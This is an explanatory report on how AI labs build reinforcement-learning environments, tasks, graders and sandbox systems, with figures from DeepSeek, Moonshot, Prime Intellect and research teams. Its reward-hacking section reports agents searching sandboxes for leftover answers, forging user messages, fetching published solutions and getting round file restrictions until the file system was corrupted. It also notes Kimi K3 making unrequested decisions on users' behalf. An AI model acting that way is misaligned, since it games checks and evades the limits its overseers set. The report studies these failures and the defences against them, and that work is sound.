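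DeepSeek's published example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget for the second day depends on the price of the hotel, *h*, in yuan:

- if *h* ≥ 800, the two meals must cost less than 350 together, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120;
- if 500 ≤ *h* < 800, one restaurant needs a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 180;
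- if 200 ≤ *h* < 500, one restaurant needs a rating of at least 3.2.

A plan with an 850-yuan hotel, two meals totaling 330 yuan at restaurants rated 4.2 and 4.0, and a 100-yuan attraction meets the conditions for that day, but would fail if the attraction cost 130 yuan. A short program can check this immediately. Finding a valid plan is harder, since a city with 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 15 attractions already allows 261,000 combinations for a single day.

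DeepSeek then had V3.2 attempt each task up to 100 times in RL and kept only the tasks it solved at least once. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. If a model's true pass rate on a task is *p*, the chance that the task survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing the filter. Yet in a group of eight attempts, the model would solve it at least once only about 8% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. So the filter is good at removing impossible tasks but doesn't ensure that the rest are usefully difficult.

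Another weakness of the method is that the same agent writes the task, the solution and the checker. If the agent misreads its own instruction, it may build the same mistake into both the solution and the checker, so that the wrong solution passes.

These general tasks were the smallest of the four sets that DeepSeek listed for V3.2:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Source of the instructions |
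| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Models |
| Repairing code | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Made by models | Models |

"Real" means the agent used actual search services and coding tools. For the search tasks, one agent picked an obscure person, place or thing, researched it on the web, and wrote a question and answer about it. Several differently configured agents then tried to answer the question, and a checking agent looked up all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the first agent's answer was right and every other answer was demonstrably wrong. This removed easy questions and those with several correct answers. DeepSeek also added some requests from its existing data for training a helpful assistant, and a model scored the responses to these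 requests against a rubric.

Starting from V3.2's fine-tuned version, DeepSeek ran RL on the small general set alone and saw substantial gains on three outside benchmarks of tool use. An earlier model, trained with RL only on search and coding, did not improve on them. DeepSeek ran this experiment itself, but it tested transfer to benchmarks that other people built. The result suggests that adding a new kind of environment can help more than adding thousands of tasks of a familiar kind.

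The tasks DeepSeek made with V3.2-Exp were also hard for stronger models. On a sample of 50, V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first try and OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking solved 62%. So a model can write tasks that it usually can't solve, which makes sense when a program, rather than the model, checks the answers.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a more systematic way to vary such tasks. The team extracted skills from user-shared instructions and arranged them in a graph. Each point is a state of the environment, such as "the table is loaded", and each line is a skill that leads to another state, such as "draw a chart". A path through the graph is a sequence of skills, and longer paths make longer tasks. For each path, the software builds the environment first, then the task, then the grader, so the team can trace a fault to the stage that caused it. Statistics on failures then change which skills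 the software picks and how it prompts the models that do the building.

### Training a model to write tasks

Nine months after V3.2, DeepSeek was training a model specifically to write tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes that the model was already beginning to construct its own training tasks, though this ability was "far from perfect". To improve it, DeepSeek defined a task as

task = (problem, environment, verification system)

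and judged each task on difficulty and correctness. A difficult task is one that isn't trivial. A correct one has no critical flaw in any of the three components or in how they fit together. For instance, the problem might ask for a file in one format while the verification system expects another.

DeepSeek used RL to train the model to write better tasks, rewarding it for both difficulty and correctness. Either reward would be easy to exploit alone. If only difficulty counted, the simplest strategy would be to write impossible tasks, such as asking for a record that the database doesn't contain. A model rewarded only for correctness could write trivial tasks. DeepSeek doesn't give the formula that combines the two scores.

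DeepSeek also keeps checking tasks after they enter training. It uses the trajectories from each new RL run to review the tasks' quality again. A stronger model may find a loophole that a weaker one never tried, so one check at the start would not be enough.

DeepSeek builds its environments for general office work from records of real use. It encourages employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their daily work and, if they wish, to send back the records. It then uses the interfaces in these records to build "mocked" tools, which imitate real software by accepting the same kinds of input, returning the same kinds of output and having the same restrictions. The tools cover common business applications and specialised internal systems.

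DeepSeek's pipeline can turn a user's complaint into a training task. For example, an employee might complain that the model reported filing an expense claim successfully when the accounting system had rejected the date format. The pipeline can rebuild the relevant tools, the way the employee made the request and the conditions that led to the failure, then let the model attempt the task many times. V3.2's agent had to invent its tools from a category and some web data, whereas the new method copies them from software people use and chooses tasks the model is known to get wrong.

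### Building and inspecting coding tasks

DeepSeek's coding tasks for V4.1-Flash come from two sources. The first is sessions in which employees and partners used a coding agent. DeepSeek keeps sessions that were very complex or in which the model did badly, and removes near-duplicates. The second is public GitHub repositories with more than a certain number of stars, which users give to projects they like.

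Several agents then build each task:

1. A planning agent decides whether the project can run inside a container and whether a program can check the work. If so, it picks a moment in a session or a past version of the code as the starting point and designs several fairly complex changes to make. It also writes specific points to check, both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.
2. A second agent installs the software and writes the instructions and test code. It tries out the result, then removes anything that could give away the solution.
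3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An independent inspecting agent reads the environment and all the attempts. It looks for technical faults, factual errors, checks that don't match the instructions, and ways to cheat.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes the errors and adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes through verification again.

In the calendar library, the planning agent could start from a recent version and ask for repeating events that work across time zones. It no longer needs to find a previously reported issue. The solving agents might then all fail the same check because the instructions don't specify a default time zone. In V3.2's pipeline, this flawed task could have entered training because a gold patch that followed the developer's unstated choice would have passed. Here, the inspecting agent can find the omission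 by comparing the failed attempts with the instructions.

Agents that inspect can also miss errors, and models from the same family may miss the same ones. DeepSeek shows that its model's performance on outside coding benchmarks kept rising with more RL on these tasks, but it doesn't separate each agent's contribution, so the results support only the pipeline as a whole.

K2-Horizon's team did nearly the opposite, putting diversity and real source material first and leaving verification out of many of its pipelines. It used Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model both to write tasks and to produce trajectories for SFT, and reports that this improved its own model. SFT can use a sensible attempt at an unverified task, but RL needs a score, so a faulty grader harms training every time the task comes up.

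### How Kimi K3 compares

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, an outside commentary, adds that software creates the tasks by combining items from a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts. The tasks include writing code, configuring a system and changing a database. Graders then check the final state to see whether the tests pass, the program compiles or the right record has changed, and ignore how convincingly the agent describes its work.

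This account is second-hand and warrants some caution. It attributes both the tasks and the graders to a system called AgentENV, but *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, another commentary, describes AgentENV only as the software that runs the sandboxes, 51 million of which Moonshot used in RL.

If the first commentary is right about the graders, Moonshot now relies less on models' judgments than it did in the tool-use demonstrations for Kimi K2, where one model simulated the tools and another judged the result. DeepSeek and Moonshot would also be alike in generating agent tasks automatically and in training their models in several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so that the models don't depend on one program's tool names and message formats. The main difference is that DeepSeek starts from records of real work and existing code, while Moonshot, according to the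 commentary, starts from a graph of concepts.

The choice of tasks affects a model's behaviour as well as its skills. In its launch announcement, Moonshot warns that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and links this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks (Kimi, 2026). A plausible reason is that asking a question rarely earns reward in such tasks, since there is often nobody in the sandbox to answer.

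### Where people still work

By DeepSeek's V3.2, agents were already installing old software and building simple environments such as the trip planner. Between V3.2 and V4.1-Flash, the company automated much of the judgement needed to make a good task.

| Step | V3.2, December 2025 | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a coding task | Taken from an existing issue and repair | An agent designs it |
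| Writing its tests | The original developer | Agents |
| Installing the software | An agent | An agent |
| Making tools for general tasks | An agent invents them | The pipeline imitates tools seen in real use |
| Finding faults | Programs and repeated attempts | An inspecting agent reads the attempts, with later reviews |
| Handling a faulty coding task | Rejected | A repair agent corrects it |

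DeepSeek reports 85,267 tasks for V3.2 but gives no count for V4.1-Flash, so the table can only compare their methods. The new method should still raise the yield, because a repair agent may be able to fix tasks with broken tests that would be lost under mining. A single repository can also provide several new tasks, even if its developers never reported a suitable bug.

People now do less of the work of building tasks and supply more of the raw material. V3.2's instructions came from the internet or from models, and DeepSeek said none came from real user interactions. For V4.1-Flash, employees and partners provide the working sessions, and employees report many of the failures. Developers outside the company still write the software that the coding tasks start from. DeepSeek's own staff presumably designed the pipeline and decided what the agents should reward, accept and reject. DeepSeek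 describes no human review of individual finished tasks, though it may well do spot checks.

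## Why a working environment is hard to get right

An environment is useful for training only if the model solves its task sometimes but not always, and the grader correctly judges which attempts succeeded. An environment can run without errors and still fail to meet these conditions. A lab can usually check whether it meets them only by running many attempts, which takes a lot of computing power and a large system of sandboxes.

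### What a group of attempts teaches

The leap-year example used a simple version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which only subtracts the group's average score. The original formula, which DeepSeek published in 2024, also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores in the group vary:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, *μ* is the group's average and *σ* its standard deviation. Researchers call *A*ᵢ the attempt's advantage.

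Say that a model makes 64 attempts at a hard task and one passes. The average is 1/64, or about 0.016. When every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), here about 0.124. The advantages are therefore

- for the success, (1 − 0.016) / 0.124 ≈ +7.94
- for each failure, (0 − 0.016) / 0.124 ≈ −0.13

Training pushes the model strongly towards the one successful trajectory and slightly away from each of the other 63. If 32 of the 64 attempts had passed, the advantage would have been +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

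As in the smaller example, a group that all fails or all passes gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the lab has paid for 64 attempts that teach the model nothing. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so training software typically adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

Dividing by *σ* magnifies rare results, since the lone success would otherwise get only +0.98. Not every lab does this, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* mentions only subtracting the average. DeepSeek also deducts points for long reasoning, so a group of 64 correct answers can still have unequal scores, although the model can learn only to be brief from such a group.

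### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The two targets are roughly consistent. At a pass rate of 2%, about 73% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success, compared with only 15% of groups of eight, by the same calculation as for DeepSeek's filter of 100 attempts. So the lowest useful pass rate depends on how many attempts a lab can make at each task.

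A task that no attempt solves may also be impossible. One founder of an environment company would accept such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee thought a lab might deliberately include some tasks with a 0% success rate, alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the model may begin to solve the 0% tasks after some training.

At the upper end, the same interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. The formula alone doesn't explain this figure, because at 70% almost every group of 64 attempts still contains both successes and failures, and the absolute values of the advantages add up to 92% of their total at 50%. The reason is presumably that the model would learn more from a harder task with the same amount of computing.

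Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models outgrow them. DeepSeek's benchmark scores show how quickly this can happen. From V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, the score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 54.4% to 74.2%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a command line, it rose from 7.6% to 30.0%. If these had been training sets, many of the DeepSWE tasks would have needed replacing, while many of the Terminal-Bench tasks would just have become useful. A frontier lab needs a continuing supply of harder tasks. Its old ones may still suit a weaker model, so they could be valuable to a lab that is further behind.

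### Reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing the intended task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models searching for a published solution, or looking at later versions of a repository that contain the fix. Interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is that it resists reward hacking, even though models had become better at not cheating over the previous year.

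GRPO reinforces a hack just as it reinforces a real solution, and the problem is worst on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts, and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 would be real successes and 196 would be false ones, so about half of the attempts that training reinforces would be wrong. On a task the model solves half the time, only about 2% of the attempts accepted by the same grader would be false. The false share can also grow during training, because a trick that works is often easier to repeat than a real solution.

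DeepSeek saw agents attempt reward hacking "frequently" during RL for V4.1, though it gives no rate. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the company's sandbox platform, describes this behaviour in more detail. Agents searched system files and logs inside their sandboxes for leftover answers, tried to forge messages from the user, and looked outside for existing solutions through the services that supply software packages. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to reach them by another route and corrupted the file system, which then shut down.

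Some of the damage was accidental. An agent working on a security exercise ran its attack in its own container instead of on the intended target and crashed the system. Another started a command whose endless output filled tens of gigabytes of storage. DeepSeek treats a crash caused by an agent as a failed attempt and also signals the crash to the training software.

Builders can remove many opportunities to cheat before training starts. DeepSeek gives separate accounts to the agents that build an environment and the agents that attempt its tasks, and specifies which network services each task may use. The training system for coding agents described in *LEGO-RL* (2026) hides a repository's history while the agent works and restores it if the grader needs it. The system also stores everything the tests require inside the environment, so a failed download can't change the score.

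Other defences depend on knowing which tricks a model is likely to try. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot's graders for graphics-chip programs penalise shortcuts such as saving inputs for reuse or calculating with less precision. In web development tasks, the model gets no reward if it fakes the result.

These measures have limits. Huang and colleagues note that checking the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended. Audits therefore include reading the trajectories, which DeepSeek's inspecting agents do before a task enters training and again after later runs. In its benchmark tests, DeepSeek cut off internet access and removed repository histories and stored packages, but the model still looked for exploits. One founder told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

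### What a bad task costs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a lab would soon spend on each task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses = $2,400

Each of these numbers is uncertain. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues saw about 100,000 tokens per attempt on frontier tasks. Their figure of 500,000 assumes another year of fivefold growth. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five uses. Using groups of 16 attempts instead of 64 would cut the estimate to a quarter.

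The $15 price is what customers paid for output from Grok 4, an xAI model. Erdil and colleagues argue that this is the right price to use because a lab could sell the same computing instead of using it for training. If the price includes a profit margin, the lab's own expense is lower. The five uses are also an assumption, and they include both research runs and the final training run.

Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab would be foolish to buy a $100 task and then spend $2,400 running it. They predicted that labs would move from automatically generated tasks to ones that full-time experts build by hand. Their conclusion suits the business of their employer, Mechanize, which sells RL tasks.

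The estimate is a reason to care about task quality, since an impossible task uses as much computing as a good one, and perhaps more if the model keeps trying until it reaches a limit. But it doesn't show that quality has to come from expensive human work. A year later, DeepSeek was getting its gains from tasks that agents built, inspected and repaired. A lab can spend the money on automatic checks instead of experts.

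### Running thousands of computers at once

Every attempt needs its own sandbox, so that one agent's changes don't affect another attempt. At 64 attempts per task, a batch of 500 tasks needs 32,000 sandboxes, which is about the most that a single job requests from DeepSeek's platform, DSec. They all have to start within a short time, because an attempt can't begin until its environment is ready.

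DSec is divided into separate units, partly to keep problems in one experiment from spreading to others. Huang and colleagues describe a unit of about 160 machines that creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and runs up to about 380,000 at once, or roughly 2,400 per machine. V4.1's training needed millions of sandboxes at once, which would take several such units.

One machine can hold many sandboxes because each is idle most of the time, waiting for the model to write its next command. In DeepSeek's measurements, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average. Single machines have run as many as 3,200 containers without trouble, or 800 microVMs. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, which isolates the agent better than a container does but needs more memory.

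Memory is a harder limit, because a sandbox's programs and data stay in memory while it waits. The median container lasted about 17 minutes, and about 1% lasted more than three hours.

The variety of environments also makes them hard to store. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 different base systems and 102,171 task-specific workspaces. Together with the microVM files, these took up more than 130 terabytes, too much to store on every machine. But a sandbox typically reads only a small part of its files (4% to 13% in DeepSeek's samples), so DSec fetches data when a program needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when each container had to download everything first.

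Faults in this system can cause wrong scores. If a service that supplies packages goes down, an agent may fail a task it would otherwise have solved, and training then pushes the model away from a sensible approach. An overloaded processor can have the same effect on a task with a time limit, such as a game that allows a few seconds per move. DSec gives such tasks priority over other work on the same machine.

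### Pausing and copying a sandbox

Moonshot's system, AgentENV, runs microVMs. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, aggressive agents had caused crashes and deadlocks in container-based sandboxes. The system's main purpose is to let Moonshot pause, copy and resume a sandbox with its files and running programs intact.

Pausing sandboxes matters because attempts vary greatly in length, and expensive chips would stand idle if training waited for the slowest. Moonshot stops generation once a certain share of the attempts have finished, updates the model, and continues the others in the next round. AgentENV saves a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49. A paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory, which saves a lot because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's own computation.

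The grader can run its tests in a disposable copy of the sandbox, which leaves the original unchanged. Saved copies also let an attempt continue after its environment fails.

*BunshinRL* (2026), which presents a competitor to AgentENV, measured how much memory copies of an environment need. For a desktop environment and 16 copies, AgentENV used 12.3 gigabytes, compared with 17.8 for CRIU (an existing Linux tool) and 10.0 for the paper's own system. AgentENV saves memory by letting the copies share whatever they haven't changed.

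A second commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, also gives a figure of 51 million sandboxes for K3. The figure is still second-hand, and it counts every sandbox created during training and evaluation, not the number running at once. One DSec unit would create that many in about 17 days.

The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that supports tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Labs can also train agents on a much smaller scale. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a system that a team and its partners built on existing software. It created just over 100,000 sandboxes in total across training and evaluation.

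Faster sandboxes don't always speed up training. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that has created millions of sandboxes. Starting them in advance shortened the wait for grading but reserved more processor time, and paired test runs didn't establish a lasting speed-up in training. The slowest part of a run may be the model's text generation, which a better sandbox system can't make faster.

### Written rules and repeated running

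A team can learn much of this from a document. The GRPO formula fits on one line, and the pass-rate targets fit in a sentence. *K2-Horizon* lists rules for large-scale RL, such as ensuring that the grader, the environment and the training software can each fail and recover without stopping the others. It also recommends detailed logs that connect each reward to its task and to the resulting change in the model. Some of the engineering takes little code once someone has worked out what to do. DeepSeek changed the standard container software in 30 lines of code so that it could combine separately stored parts of an environment.

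Labs gain other knowledge by trying things that fail. DeepSeek wanted to keep a steady number of attempts running even though they finish at different times. It first added tasks a whole batch at a time, which made its training measurements fluctuate sharply. Then it added a new task whenever all the attempts at an old one had finished, but a single slow attempt could hold everything up. Finally, it counted finished attempts across all tasks and started a new task whenever enough had finished. DeepSeek published all three versions, so another lab can skip the first two.

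Pass rates are harder to transfer between labs because they depend on the model as well as the task. A task that one lab's model solves 5% of the time may be impossible for another's and trivial for a third. Lists of known hacks also go out of date, and Huang and colleagues describe continually strengthening DSec as models change. Even with a complete copy of DeepSeek's software and tasks, a lab would have to run its own model, read the trajectories and fix the problems it found, then repeat much of the work for its next model.

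## What published reports and open code pass on

No complete copy of DeepSeek's system is public. A newcomer can get a pipeline description from one lab, sandbox software from another and a set of tasks from a third.

### What labs disclose

Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing and training tools, publishes more about its RL than DeepSeek or Moonshot, which release their models' weights but less of the material behind them. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open base model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and spent two months on SFT and RL with 512 chips. Prime Intellect released the resulting model, the training software and all the environments.

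| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | INTELLECT-3, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Described | Outlined | Described, with code |
| How the tasks are made | Described step by step | Outlined in commentaries | Described; many tasks come from public collections |
| Number of tasks | Not given | None known | Given for most environments |
| Task files | Not released | None known | Released |
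| Graders | Not released | None known | Released |
| Sandbox software | Described | Released | Described; available as a service |

The INTELLECT-3 environments contain about 73,000 tasks in mathematics, science, logic, programming and web research, plus more than 20,000 containers with software projects to repair. Most tasks are problems with a short answer or a set of tests. The environments include nothing comparable to DeepSeek's imitation office software.

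Z.ai discloses a good deal about its methods. Its February report, *GLM-5* (2026), presents new algorithms for asynchronous agent RL, in which the model keeps attempting tasks while the training software updates it. Z.ai also released the GLM-5 model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less, and none is known to have released the training tasks or graders behind its leading model. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare their research agent with systems from all three companies and write that the best systems often rely on proprietary models, data and pipelines "with limited transparency". This is an outside judgement about one kind of agent, but it fits what Barber and Denain's interviewees said about secrecy.

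### The open tools

Prime Intellect's verifiers library gives a newcomer a standard way to write an environment. Each environment is a small Python package with four parts: a table of tasks, a procedure for running an attempt, a "rubric" that computes the score, and a function that loads everything. For the leap-year bug, the newcomer would supply the repository, the instruction and the tests, and the library would run thousands of attempts in parallel. The same package can test a model, generate examples for SFT or provide the reward in RL.

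The Environments Hub is a public registry for these packages. Prime Intellect's training software, prime-rl, can install one by name and start a run. In the talk *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) showed a small environment for searching Wikipedia. Training on it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from about 55% to 89%, roughly level with much larger models on that one task. Brown put the number of builders and environments in the hundreds. Prime Intellect's staff reviewed a smaller collection by hand, so quality elsewhere on the Hub probably varies.

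Environments written for one training program may not run in another. OpenEnv addresses this by giving newcomers a common way to connect an agent to an environment. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation, it also offers ready-made environments for games, coding and web browsing. Its technical committee includes Meta's PyTorch group, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Prime Intellect. The project doesn't give newcomers much help with grading, since it leaves rewards to whichever library the builder already uses, according to its June 2026 announcement, *OpenEnv*. The announcement lists automatic measurement of an environment's quality as future work and calls the project "still early".

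According to the software directory entry *AgentENV*, Moonshot's sandbox system became public on 23 July 2026, about a week after the first previews of Kimi K3. Open Source For You reports that it carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, even commercially. The project's description, reproduced in CodeKK's *AgentENV* listing, says the system runs at a scale of 1.5 million container images in production. The download contains only the software for running such a collection, so a newcomer still has to supply the machines, tasks and graders.

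Open tools have also begun to support training inside commercial scaffolds. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier open training software couldn't easily handle programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which run several processes and keep their own state. Its framework, posted in July, puts a lightweight proxy between the scaffold and the training software. Two months later, DeepSeek described its own arrangement for training across scaffolds.

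### Three attempts to follow the recipe

Prime Intellect post-trained INTELLECT-3 from the same base model that Z.ai had already post-trained, so comparing the two versions is one test of how far open methods go. INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, about 8 points above Z.ai's version. An outside team therefore got more from a base model than its maker had, at least on this benchmark and a few months later.

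Three research teams went further in 2026 and built their own training tasks.

| | QUEST, May | SETA, July | Agent-World, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the model | 35 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
| Training material | About 8,000 tasks | 560 of 4,567 environments | 1,978 environments, 5,000 RL tasks and 40,000 trajectories |
| Benchmark | Mind2Web 2 (web research) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | MCP-Mark (tool use) |
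| Score after training | 30.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Closed systems | OpenAI Deep Research 28.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5 13.9% | Four models, 33.3% to 54.7% |

QUEST came closest to closed systems. Xie and colleagues, mostly at Ohio State University, wanted an agent that could search the web and write reports with citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from trending search terms, browsed the web and arranged the facts it found into a rubric tree, a hierarchy of conditions that a good answer must meet. It then turned the tree into a question, and GPT-5 wrote the program that scores answers. An existing open agent produced the example trajectories.

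QUEST beat OpenAI's Deep Research, a product from early 2025, on all five benchmarks where both have scores. Its win on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, depended on a different way of managing the model's limited context. With its usual method, QUEST scored 45.5%, against 51.5% for Deep Research. QUEST trailed Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on all five benchmarks where both have scores. Xie and colleagues released the models, data and training scripts, but the system still uses a closed model, GPT-5-mini, to summarise the web pages it visits.

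Their report also passes on some failures. For open-ended reports, a judging model first scored each report alone, and about half received nearly full marks. The team then had it compare each report with one from a stronger model and record a win, tie or loss. Almost every report lost, which again left little to learn from. The version that worked compares the two numerically:

score = *J*(new report) / [*J*(new report) + *J*(reference report)]

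*J* is the judge's overall mark, from 0 to 1. If the new report gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.80, the score is about 0.47, which earns half the full reward even though the judge rated the new report lower. A score below 0.425 earns nothing. Another team can adopt this rule without repeating the two failures.

In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned data-science notebooks, lists of commands and questions from sites such as Stack Overflow into command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 generated all the tasks, and the team then had it make the easy ones harder and the hard ones easier. Among the simplified tasks, the median share of tests that the student model passed rose from 6% to 38%.

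Shen and colleagues also gave partial credit. An attempt scores the fraction of tests it passes, plus 0.2 if it passes them all, so six out of eight earns 0.75 and eight out of eight earns 1.2. This raised the share of tasks with usefully different scores from 49% to 86%. RL ran on a single machine with eight chips and lifted the 8-billion-parameter model from 3.1% to 10.7%, averaged over eight test runs. (The 12% in the paper's abstract is the best run.)

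The gain was much less certain for a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from 40% to 43% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek reports 82.7% for the same model without this training, using its own scaffold and a revised version of the benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the scaffold and test settings may matter far more than this round of training did. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1% on the revised version.

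*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, greatly improved small models, but they still scored well below closed ones. An agent collected real data from the web, built databases and wrote tools for them, and a program or a judging model scored the tasks. The trained 14-billion-parameter model reached 13.3% on MCP-Mark, compared with 3.4% for the ordinary version of the same model. On BFCL V4, a second tool-use benchmark, it rose from 41.0% to 55.8%, while the weakest closed model in the comparison scored 62.9%.

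According to the abstract, these models consistently outperform strong proprietary ones, but in the results table they average below all four proprietary models on every benchmark suite. Two of their averages also look too high. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, Dong and colleagues report averages of 65.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 61.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one, but the three component scores for each model average 60.9% and 54.6%. For the comparison models, the reported averages are within about 1.5 points of the average of their component scores.

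The experiment on the number of environments is more informative. When Dong and colleagues increased the number from zero to 1,978, the average score across four areas rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first 500. A small team might therefore get much of the benefit with fewer environments than a large lab uses, though the experiment used small models and can't show where a frontier model would stop improving.

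### What the recipe leaves out

All three projects needed strong models as well as a written method. QUEST and SETA bought access to models from closed labs. Agent-World used an open model from OpenAI to build its environments, but its 40,000 starter trajectories came from a private ByteDance model. A team with the same papers but only a weak model might have done much worse.

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger teacher model improved results more than its published method for constructing tasks did. The team built 112,686 office tasks covering 612 occupations and fine-tuned models on a teacher's attempts at them. Planning the tasks better and repairing faulty ones together added 81 points on an Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Using a stronger teacher on the same tasks added 235 points. On the usual Elo scale, models with these gains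 would beat the unimproved versions about 61% and 79% of the time, respectively.

RL on new environments doesn't always transfer, even when training seems to be going well. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports training a 27-billion-parameter open model with RL on 1,516 environments, most of which a teacher solved in one to six of eight attempts. The pass rate on the test rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The training reward kept rising after the test score levelled off, so a team watching only the reward would have thought the method was still working.

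Better tasks may explain some successes. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes how a team outside Moonshot trained the company's open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved significantly across five independent sets of test tasks (*p* < 0.001). The improvement was also significant on the three sets released after the team had collected its training data (*p* = 0.004), which makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation. Because the two studies differ in model, tasks and tests, they don't prove that expert-built tasks are better, but they show that having about 1,500 environments and a standard algorithm isn't enough to predict the result.

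Published recipes also differ on how to treat crashes during training. If a sandbox fails, Prime Intellect excludes the attempt so that the model isn't penalized for a technical fault. DeepSeek counts a crash caused by the agent as a failure, which discourages agents from causing crashes. Both rules are sensible, but a newcomer has to be able to tell whether the sandbox or the agent caused a crash.

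Realism is the topic the literature covers least. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey with more than 300 references, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found established ways to check whether an environment is correct, but far less on measuring diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real setting. A newcomer can learn from papers how to test a grader, but not how to tell whether a copy of an airline's website is close enough to the original.

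### Following techniques through citations

Citations give dates for some of the borrowing between labs. One example is a change to Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns training errors into changes to the weights). Ordinary Muon treats the weights for all of a model's attention heads (parts that each relate words in the text in a different way) as one block, while "head-wise" Muon adjusts each head's weights separately. DeepSeek adopted the head-wise version for V4.1-Flash in September 2026, found that it worked better, and noted that GLM-5 in February and Kimi K3 in July had also validated it. Three competing labs reported the same small improvement within seven months. DeepSeek doesn't say it got the idea from the other two, so the citation is stronger evidence that the labs agree than that DeepSeek copied them.

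Asynchronous RL has a longer trail:

- In May 2025, researchers published AReaL, an open system for it.
- In December 2025, Senghaas and colleagues credited AReaL and another project, PipelineRL, with popularising the version they used. It updates the model in the middle of an attempt.
- In February 2026, Z.ai presented its own algorithms in *GLM-5*.
- In September 2026, DeepSeek cited *GLM-5* and another 2026 report when it described using asynchronous generation for nearly all its RL and distillation.

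The details kept changing as the methods spread. Prime Intellect's software starts a new group of attempts whenever another finishes. DeepSeek tried much the same rule and dropped it. So a published method can give a lab a starting point but still fail on its workload.

In environment building, the clearest example of a technique spreading is the use of a project's tests as the grader. SWE-bench, a benchmark presented at a conference in 2024, established this method for repairing real software. SWE-Gym used it to create 2,438 training tasks in December 2024, and R2E-Gym and SWE-smith expanded it in April 2025. Eight months later, INTELLECT-3 included software for running tasks in both of those formats, along with an adapted version of R2E-Gym's scaffold.

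In July 2026, SETA, by Shen and colleagues, applied two checks to command-line tasks that have no repository history, citing SWE-bench for both. Every test must fail if the agent does nothing and pass when a reference solution runs. The same agent wrote the solution and the tests, so both could contain the same mistake, and Shen and colleagues added a third check to catch this. A judging model read the attempts at tasks that no agent had solved and found design flaws in 94 of those tasks.

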